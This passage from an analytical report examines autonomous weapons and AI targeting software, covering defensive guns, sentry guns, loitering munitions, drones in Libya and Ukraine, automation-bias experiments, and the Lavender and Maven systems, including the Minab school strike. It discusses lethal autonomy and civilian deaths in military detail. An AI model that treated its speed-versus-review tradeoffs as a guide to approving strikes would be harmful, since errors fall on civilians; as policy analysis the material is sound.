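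The ship-based Phalanx can fire at fast attack boats as well as incoming projectiles, while the Centurion, a similar gun based on land, engages only projectiles. SIPRI attributes the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong target on land. It assumes that such guns normally fire with a person on the loop, but found too little public information to compare different forces' rules.

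Longer-range defences give their crews more choice. Aegis, which connects a warship's sensors and weapons, can attack as well as defend, but its fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. With Patriot and Iron Dome, which intercept missiles and rockets over land, crews either approve each launch or supervise, depending on the threat and how close it is. Iron Dome also predicts where each rocket will land and assesses whether it is worth intercepting.

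A tank's crew can shut down a malfunctioning active protection system but cannot judge individual shots. These systems, such as Israel's Trophy, detect an incoming rocket or missile and fire at it just before it hits. According to figures SIPRI quotes, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 1.3 seconds, which is barely enough time for a crew member to notice it. All 17 designs in SIPRI's survey run the whole sequence from detection to firing by themselves.

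These systems protect people by targeting only projectiles. They can still hurt bystanders, because many fire explosives outwards from the vehicle. The United States pioneered the technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly out of concern for civilians and friendly troops. Israel used Trophy in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without causing civilian casualties.

### Guns that watch a border

Sentry guns select people as targets. South Korea's Super aEgis II can detect a human-sized target 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. It recognises people mainly by heat and movement, so it cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to carry out every step by itself, including a spoken warning, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered it in three modes, one for each of the loop labels. In the strictest mode, an operator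 enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives the order to fire. According to SIPRI, DODAAM told the BBC that every customer used that mode, though this is the manufacturer's account of what its customers do.

Two older sentry guns, South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech, can reportedly only alert an operator, who takes over, talks to the detected person through the gun's loudspeaker and decides whether to shoot. Israel has used the Sentry Tech along the Gaza border. Scharre (2018) wrote that South Korea had deployed a sentry gun in the demilitarized zone facing the North, but SIPRI reported that the armistice forbids weapons there and that South Korea had never fielded either of its own sentry gun models in the zone.

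A sentry gun's operator has far more time to decide than a ship's crew. Someone walking towards a fence from 2 km away takes over 20 minutes to reach it, so the operator can look, call out and look again. The remaining arguments for letting the gun fire by itself are that it would save staff or keep watch without lapses, and the customers apparently did not find these sufficient.

### Weapons that search an area

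Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles, and it reportedly uses radar images to reject buses, cars and buildings. In 2017, it was the only operational guided missile SIPRI knew of that selected its own targets. It had no mode that let an operator approve the attack after launch, but crews could choose to guide it by laser instead. The Norwegian company Kongsberg gave its Naval Strike Missile a library of ship profiles and estimated that the missile's chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake was close to zero.

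SIPRI found four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets without an operator, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the Orbiter 1K. The original Harpy can only work this way. The other three also have a mode in which an operator watches through a camera and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Full autonomy seems to be used only against air defences, whose radars give the weapon a distinctive signal when they transmit. In April 2016, Azerbaijan used Harops to strike six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers. Its forces reportedly kept an operator involved, so the deaths on the bus are not evidence of a weapon choosing people as targets on its own.

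Nobody can stop a sensor-fuzed bomb or a Harpy once it is on its way. But each of the bomb's munitions can strike only what passes beneath it as it falls, while a Harpy searches a wide area and may attack a radar that nobody had found at launch. The commander therefore has much more to foresee with a Harpy, even though both weapons have the same label.

The United States, Germany and Britain each started work on loitering munitions that, like the Harpy, would attack autonomously, and then cancelled them. Cost and technical problems contributed, but SIPRI also cites the controversy over autonomous targeting. The U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

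### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon attacked people comes from a United Nations (2021) report by the experts who monitor the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, with Turkish help, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The experts wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The experts wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

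The passage does not establish that a robot killed anyone, though headlines called this the first killing by a robot. Because of the word "or", any given attack could have come from a Kargu-2 or from a remotely piloted aircraft. A drone programmed to attack without a data link may have searched for its own targets, as "find" suggests, or it may have followed a target somebody had already marked, which also requires no link. The experts do not give the place, target and result of any particular Kargu-2 attack. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that they do not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

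The phrase "suffered significant casualties" has caused particular confusion. A news article reproduced in the ICRC's casebook uses it to describe what the drones did to Haftar's forces. In the experts' text, it refers to Pantsir air-defence systems, which are vehicles armed with guns and missiles. Crew members may well have died, but the experts do not say so, or say which weapon hit the vehicles.

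Statements by the manufacturer, STM, cast doubt on the experts' account but don't disprove it. PAX's *Slippery Slope* (2021) reports that STM had advertised that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". Flying to coordinates entered by a person is a much weaker ability than choosing a target. After the UN report appeared, STM denied that its drone could strike autonomously at all, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, but the company had an obvious reason to deny it. The experts' account is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and some evidence that forces there set it to attack without an operator.

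### Ukraine: finishing the attack without the pilot

The most common kind of autonomy in Ukraine is narrower than the Harpy's. A pilot flies a small drone by watching video from its camera, and often loses the radio link on the final approach because jamming or a hill blocks the signal. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks a target and software keeps the drone flying at it. The TFL-1, a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 450 metres in about 16 seconds. If the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if a civilian walks up to the target.

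Russian forces intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed, and Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes how the drone locks on to its target and continues after losing its signal. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* reports that Ukraine has introduced dozens of such guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and that Russia has deployed the technology too. It adds that people in the industry concede the software often still needs work. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use of the technology to 2025 for short-range quadcopters and to 2026 for fixed-wing drones, which fly further.

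The operator of a LITAVR, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, confirms the target by eye at up to 2 km and presses a button, and the drone then closes in by itself. According to *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system*, the operator can still control the thrust or detonate the drone, so a person chooses the target and can abort the attack.

It is harder to tell who selects the target with drones that fly further. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with satellite images, then switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach, where software picks out military equipment in the video. That account, in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), describes a design rather than a particular strike. In April 2026 Ukraine's Azov corps published footage of attacks on Russian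 supply routes, where its crews use Hornet drones against trucks. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* wrote that the Hornet "identifies its target and attacks", but a witness beside the road cannot tell whether a distant pilot has approved the target.

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that drones in Ukraine typically do not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a developer for Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides already had this ability but did not use it widely.

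### Ukraine: drones that chose for themselves

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that his country had tested fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and then, with no communication link to anyone, began searching for targets. He told reporters that "everything that it finds in that particular area will be dead", according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. Later flights by piloted drones indicated that the targets hit included a couple of soldiers and a truck.

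The evidence for this is weak. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the drones sent back no video, Kokhanovskyy was not there, and the government has not confirmed the test. He also makes drones for a living. But he was describing something his own government forbids. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine bans its drones from autonomously making the final selection of human targets, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax the ban. Kokhanovskyy says his side never used the method more widely.

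There is better evidence for a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged drone called a Molniya crashed into a wall near a petrol station and exploded, killing three civilians, including a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station and then choose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

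The investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. This shows that they had no pilot, but not that they chose their targets, because a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The Nvidia computer modules in the wreckage are stronger evidence that they did. The contents of the modules were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, say the code revealed which kinds of object the drones could recognise and attack. Reporters from *The New York Times* photographed the modules in two other drones, but Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) points out that their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

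Even on the Ukrainian account, the software did not target the three people who died, because the drone hit a wall on its way to something else. A badly steered missile could have killed them in the same way, although a pilot watching the video might have seen people running and steered the drone away.

Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine was running its own tests of self-targeting systems in Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Both countries, then, widely use last-stage guidance, but drones that select their own targets are mostly still in trials.

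### Israel, China and the United States

There is more public evidence of the equipment these three countries fielded in 2025 and 2026 than of the modes in which their forces use it. Israeli companies describe the modes they sell, but their brochures do not show which one a crew chose. There is even less evidence for China. Scharre wrote in 2018 that China had reportedly copied the Harpy. A faithful copy would attack without human approval, but that report does not show whether Chinese engineers added a link to an operator.

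Small Wars Journal reports that the United States already uses software to help find, identify and rank targets, including in the war with Iran, and that current plans for its use leave the final decision to a person. This description fits American offensive strikes better than it fits a Phalanx in automatic mode.

The United States plans to use drones and robots on a larger scale. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up their use across the armed forces (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service is to set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous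 Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) quotes the command's mission as including "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. The mission does not specify who approves an engagement, and many of the vehicles may carry no weapon. But a force that buys drones in very large numbers will find it harder to give each one a pilot.

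### Why crews hand over more of the work

Speed is the oldest reason for letting a weapon fire without a person's approval. A missile that skims the sea stays below the horizon until it is fairly close. If a ship detects one at 20 km, the missile arrives in about 67 seconds at 300 metres per second, just under the speed of sound, or about 29 seconds at 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound. Suppose the crew wants to destroy it at least 5 km away, tracking and launch take 6 seconds (the time SIPRI gives for Britain's Rapier from detection to launch), and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to fly 5 km. The crew then has about 34 seconds to decide whether to fire at the slower missile, and about 6 seconds for the faster one.

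| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 680 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it hits the ship | 67 s | 29 s |
| Time until it is 5 km away | 50 s | 22 s |
| After 6 s for tracking and launch | 44 s | 16 s |
| After 10 s for the interceptor's flight | 34 s | 6 s |

An officer who needs 15 seconds to check a target can approve a shot at the slower missile with time to spare, but has only 6 seconds against the faster one. The ship can then either fire without approval or give up the early shot and rely on its last-resort gun, which leaves even less time to approve. Detecting the missile farther away would help as much as automation. An aircraft with radar can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon, so the time available depends partly on what other equipment the navy has bought.

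Large numbers of attackers cause the same difficulty even when they are slow. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes nearly seven minutes to cover 20 km, which is enough time to check one drone. But a supervisor who needs 15 seconds for each engagement can check only four a minute. If ten drones arrive every minute, the backlog grows by six a minute. After five minutes it reaches 30 drones, or seven and a half minutes of work.

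If the supervisor must approve each shot, the defence does not fire at the six unchecked targets, and the drones get through. If the supervisor can only veto shots, the defence fires at all six without anyone having looked at them, and may shoot down an aircraft that should not have been a target. The supervisor is equally overloaded in both cases. A commander facing explosive drones will usually prefer to risk a mistaken shot, unless there are airliners nearby.

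At 15 seconds each, keeping up with ten engagements a minute would take two and a half supervisors working without a pause, so three in practice. Some new systems need many more. Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that involves people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). At the same pace, one person would need 16 minutes to check 64 engagements. A supervisor could instead approve a whole group at once, but would then be checking a description of the group rather than each object in it.

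Jamming also pushes armies towards autonomy. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that AI guidance defeats jamming because there is no longer a link to jam. Armies can also use a link that jamming cannot reach. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, Russia began fitting Starlink satellite terminals to its drones in large numbers and, as a result, intensified its strikes on Ukrainian logistics in January 2026. Both methods keep a person in control until impact, so jamming does not prove that drones must choose their own targets.

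Every drone on a cable still needs a pilot, however, so cables don't ease the shortage of people. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and that machines hold more and more of its front line. Drone pilots have also become prime targets, according to Kramer. Last-stage guidance eases the shortage only slightly, because it frees the pilot just a few seconds early. A drone that searches for its own targets frees the pilot altogether, so the shortage of pilots may prove a stronger reason for full autonomy than jamming is.

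Soldiers also have their own reasons to keep control. A weapon that cannot be called back may hit friendly troops who have moved into the area, or be wasted on a target that has already been destroyed. The customers who wanted a password on the Super aEgis II were buying it to guard their air bases, where most of the people walking around are on their own side.

### What the three labels hide

The labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" conflate whether a person chose the target with whether a person can still stop the attack. A pilot first flies a Ukrainian drone with last-stage guidance by hand, then marks a truck, which counts as approving the engagement. Once the link fails, nobody can stop the attack, but the drone is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition because a person selected the truck. The Phalanx is autonomous because it selects its own targets,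 even though a sailor can switch it off.

The Molniya is harder to classify. Its operators chose a particular petrol station, and one could argue that the drone only decided which part of it to hit, which would make it semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's definition it was autonomous, because a match between the camera image and a stored profile was meant to trigger the strike. The headlines called it "fully autonomous", which obscures the human decision to attack a civilian petrol station, the worst decision in the affair if the Ukrainian account is right.

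An operator may have the power to stop a weapon but be unable to use that power in practice. The crew of a tank with Trophy can turn the system off, so they count as humans on the loop, but each shot is over in a fraction of a second, too fast for them to stop. A Harop operator can abort until a few seconds before impact, which is a real veto if the video is clear and the link holds.

A label such as "in the loop" also doesn't indicate what the person knows. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to SIPRI, the ship's Aegis system had correctly detected that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, and had passed this to the crew. The officers who gave the order to fire were fully in the loop, but they were under stress and already expecting an attack, and they believed the aircraft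 was a fighter descending towards them.

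## How well do people check the targets a machine proposes?

The officers of the *Vincennes* had correct information from their ship's computer and disregarded it. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice when it is better than one's own judgment. The opposite error, automation bias, is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to act on a bad recommendation, or to do nothing because no alarm sounded.

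Both errors matter for decision-support systems, programs that propose or rank targets for a person who then decides whether to strike. If that person rarely notices a wrong proposal, having a human in the loop does little to protect people the software has wrongly listed.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Some of the early military research concerned the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the U.S. Navy can redirect to a new target in flight. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings examined how much of the decision to redirect a missile software should make. Tests of a rough prototype showed that more automation did not necessarily improve operators' performance. They also showed a potential for automation bias, which Cummings described as a tendency not to look for contrary evidence once a computer has offered a solution.

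Twenty years later, Horowitz and Kahn tested the effect on a much larger scale in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. But only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works, so the sample contained few experts.

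The earlier survey included no soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from that survey who were of similar age and had been to university. Each participant saw ten aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then made a recommendation, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

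In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to change their answer 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task. The 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians) do not overlap. Both rates probably understate the influence of bad advice, because participants whose first answer was already wrong had nothing to change.

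Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap. The cadets did score much higher on knowledge and experience of AI in the earlier survey. But in the statistical model comparing the two groups, knowledge and experience of AI had no detectable effect, while being a cadet did. The cadets may instead have taken a test about enemy aircraft more seriously. They also took it in 2025, three years after the civilians.

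The cadets' result does fit a pattern in research outside the military. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The evidence of bias was much weaker where experts did a realistic task. Laboratory measurements of bias in the public may therefore exaggerate how readily a trained analyst defers to a machine.

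The aircraft test may instead overstate how well people check a machine's targets. Participants made up their minds before they saw the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the software's answer first. Participants could also check the advice by looking at an aircraft's wing, but nobody can tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to a militia, or whether a building that was a barracks ten years ago still is one.

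The same experiment is less informative about algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues report it in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But only about half of all trials included correct advice, so these figures would mean that people turned down correct advice about nine times in ten. The count appears to include everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was correct, even if that answer was also correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

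### What makes checking better or worse

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 10% of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the errors. The reviewer stops 30 of the 100 wrong proposals and lets 70 through. If the reviewer rejects no good proposals, 7.2% of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 10% without review. The table varies these invented figures.

| Illustrative case | Proposals | Wrong | Caught | Wrong but approved |
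|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong, reviewer catches 30% | 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Reviewer catches 60% | 1,000 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Only 5% wrong, reviewer catches 30% | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Only 2% wrong, reviewer catches 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| The same, with ten times the proposals | 10,000 | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The reviewer in the fourth row is less careful because people tend to check better software less carefully. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 49 good proposals in a row does not expect the fiftieth to be bad. The better software is still safer per proposal, even though the reviewer contributes almost nothing. That gain disappears if the force uses the time it saves to attack ten times as many targets.

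Reviewers can sometimes be right most often by always deferring to the software. Suppose 10% of the proposals are wrong and a reviewer's quick check gives the correct answer 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 proposals, the check raises doubts about 80 of the 100 bad ones and 180 of the 900 good ones. So 69% of the reviewer's doubts are mistaken, and a reviewer whose superiors count mistaken rejections will learn to ignore those doubts. But if a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed target, a strike is justified only when the target is at least 90% likely to be genuine, and the targets the reviewer doubts are only 69% likely to be. Reviewers therefore need to know which error their commander considers worse.

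More time helps if reviewers can use it to find new information. In one experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the automation significantly more often, although their general approach to the problem didn't change significantly. A reviewer with a few seconds can check that the picture on the screen matches the label beside it. Finding out whether the picture is recent, or who uses the building now, requires consulting another source.

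That source must also be independent. Checking a building against the same database the software used to propose it will only confirm the proposal, whereas fresh satellite images or a local business directory could show that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias prompt users to verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

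What people are told about a system's reliability also affects how they use it. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians barely reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. That is reasonable if such descriptions are true, but in this experiment the adviser was equally likely to give good advice under both descriptions. An army that overstates how well it has tested its software could therefore mislead its better-trained officers most.

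Training improves people's skill at the task as well as their use of the software. In practice before the experiment, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%, not much better than guessing between two options. But training does not make up for a confusing display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares the U.S. Army's Patriot crews with the Navy's Aegis crews to show that an organisation's rules and procedures matter.

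Reviewers' behaviour also depends on who will answer for a mistake. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", letting users feel that the computer caused the harm rather than them. The risk is greater if users see the system as an authority. An officer who rejects a proposal and lets an enemy commander escape has made a visible personal choice, whereas one who approves a bad proposal can point out that the system recommended it and that everyone else approved such proposals too.

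### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations of careless approval concern Lavender, software that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. They said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and at one stage listed as many as 37,000 suspected members. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though the military knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

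If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. Confirming that a target was a man would identify women listed by mistake but not male civilians. On this account, review would have caught very few of the errors.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike.

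Neither side has published the records that would show how long reviewers took or how many names they removed. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the commanders' choice of a confidence level determined in advance roughly how many innocent people would be on the list, and analysts would still have had to identify them.

### Maven before the war with Iran

The main American decision-support system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and marks possible targets. Its appeal is speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war.

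Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 and Livingstone (2026) cites in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The software has changed since then, so these figures may not describe the current version.

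With software of that quality, much of what looks like algorithm aversion would be good judgment. Suppose the 60% and 84% figures described yes-or-no decisions, and that the analyst's errors were independent of the software's. The analyst would then be right 78% of the time when the two disagreed and 89% of the time when they agreed, compared with 84% overall. So even mediocre software can improve the result, provided that the analyst reaches a judgment before seeing the software's.

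There is little evidence on whether Maven has spared civilians in practice. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) studied its early use in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, so the increase in harm does not show that the software caused it. The increase does count against assuming that faster analysis makes strikes more careful.

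### Thousands of targets in Iran

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). The military has also publicly confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026).

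Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports a total of 13,500 American strikes, almost all with Maven's support. "Support" can mean anything from proposing the target to matching a weapon to a target that people had chosen years before, so the total should not be read as the number of targets a machine picked.

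The role of language models is also unclear. The Decoder attributes the first day's suggestions to Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

The number of proposals alone makes careful review difficult. If a cell of 20 people had to check 1,000 proposals in a 12-hour shift, each person would have about 14 minutes per proposal. That is enough to look at recent images and search for the site online, but not to trace every record back to its origin. The real staff may have been larger, and planners had probably examined many of the targets before the war. Still, critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster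 than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded the missiles were American and had killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. As of June, the United States had admitted only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a nearby base of the Revolutionary Guards, part of Iran's armed forces.

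The error began long before the war. The Los Angeles Times, as relayed by The Decoder, reported that an American analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the analyst's note and the military's computer systems were not linked. Official records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guards facility. In a letter to the Pentagon, the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the site had stayed on the target list when public data clearly showed that it was a school.

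People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day. EconoTimes, which relays their account, adds that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes.

Commanders' databases contained alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, but senior officers bypassed them for "expediency", according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, a CNN report based on unnamed sources. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), a New Arab article relaying CNN's reporting, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets. If both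 accounts are correct, staff trusted the software's targets but ignored its alerts to check them. This looks more like a preference for whatever output kept the campaign moving than a general faith in machines.

One independent check was also missing. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts. Such specialists would have been looking for civilians rather than targets, so they would have had a better chance of questioning the label.

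Several things about the AI's part are still not publicly known:

- whether Maven analysed the site at all, or only copied the label from the old record;
- whether the alert about outdated intelligence appeared beside Maven's recommendation, or somewhere the reviewers were not looking;
- whether a language model handled the entry for the school;
- who approved the target, how long they spent on it and what else they looked at.

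The Pentagon's investigators have examined whether AI models were to blame, according to The New York Times, but the Pentagon had not published their findings by late October. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes that a person made the final decision, but that does not establish how much checking the person did. Even without Maven, officers working from the same records by hand might have chosen the same building. They would probably have worked through the list more slowly, which might or might not have given someone time to notice the error.

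Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always review all the relevant intelligence after a noteworthy strike, but by early July nobody had ordered them to do so for the Minab strike, according to Cohen's sources. A U.S. official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Without such reviews, a military cannot learn how many bad proposals its officers approve, because a wrong strike that nobody examines stays in the records as a success.

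The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting, describes changes Central Command has since made, including dozens of alterations to Maven that let it reassess old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and review planned targets again before a strike. The public information is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't come from the database that was wrong. But Maven still cannot correct the official records, and extra flags will not help if commanders bypass them, as they reportedly bypassed the earlier ones.

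### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

Maven is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definitions, because people select the targets and other equipment strikes them. Some critics think this classification keeps the most important machinery from being scrutinized. The missile only hits the coordinates it receives, but the software that listed them may have determined who dies. In the illustrative case above, the reviewer changes the outcome for only 30 of the 1,000 proposals, and the other 970 end as they would have if the software had been connected directly to the missiles.

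States that have joined a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The phrase covers more than objects that explode, so supporters of such reviews can argue that software for generating targets is at least a means or method. If so, the military would have to test it under realistic conditions before using it, and again after major changes. The draft text before the UN expert group, which refers to "functionally integrated technological components", and the CSIS proposal to widen the definition of autonomy both lean toward treating such software as a weapon.

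The main argument against counting target-proposing software as a weapon is that a person still decides. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that human commanders order the strikes, according to The Yeshiva World. An officer can reject a proposal, ask for more evidence or hold fire for reasons that are not in the data. It would also be hard to say which software counts as a weapon, because armies use the same software to move supplies and find their own troops. An error in a paper map or an analyst's spreadsheet can put a school on a target list too. In Minab, the false label was in a database that few people would call a weapon.

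Treating the software as the weapon that chose the school also raises a moral concern, because commanders who bypassed a warning can more easily blame a technical fault. The people who approve a strike must remain responsible for that decision, however the law classifies their tools.

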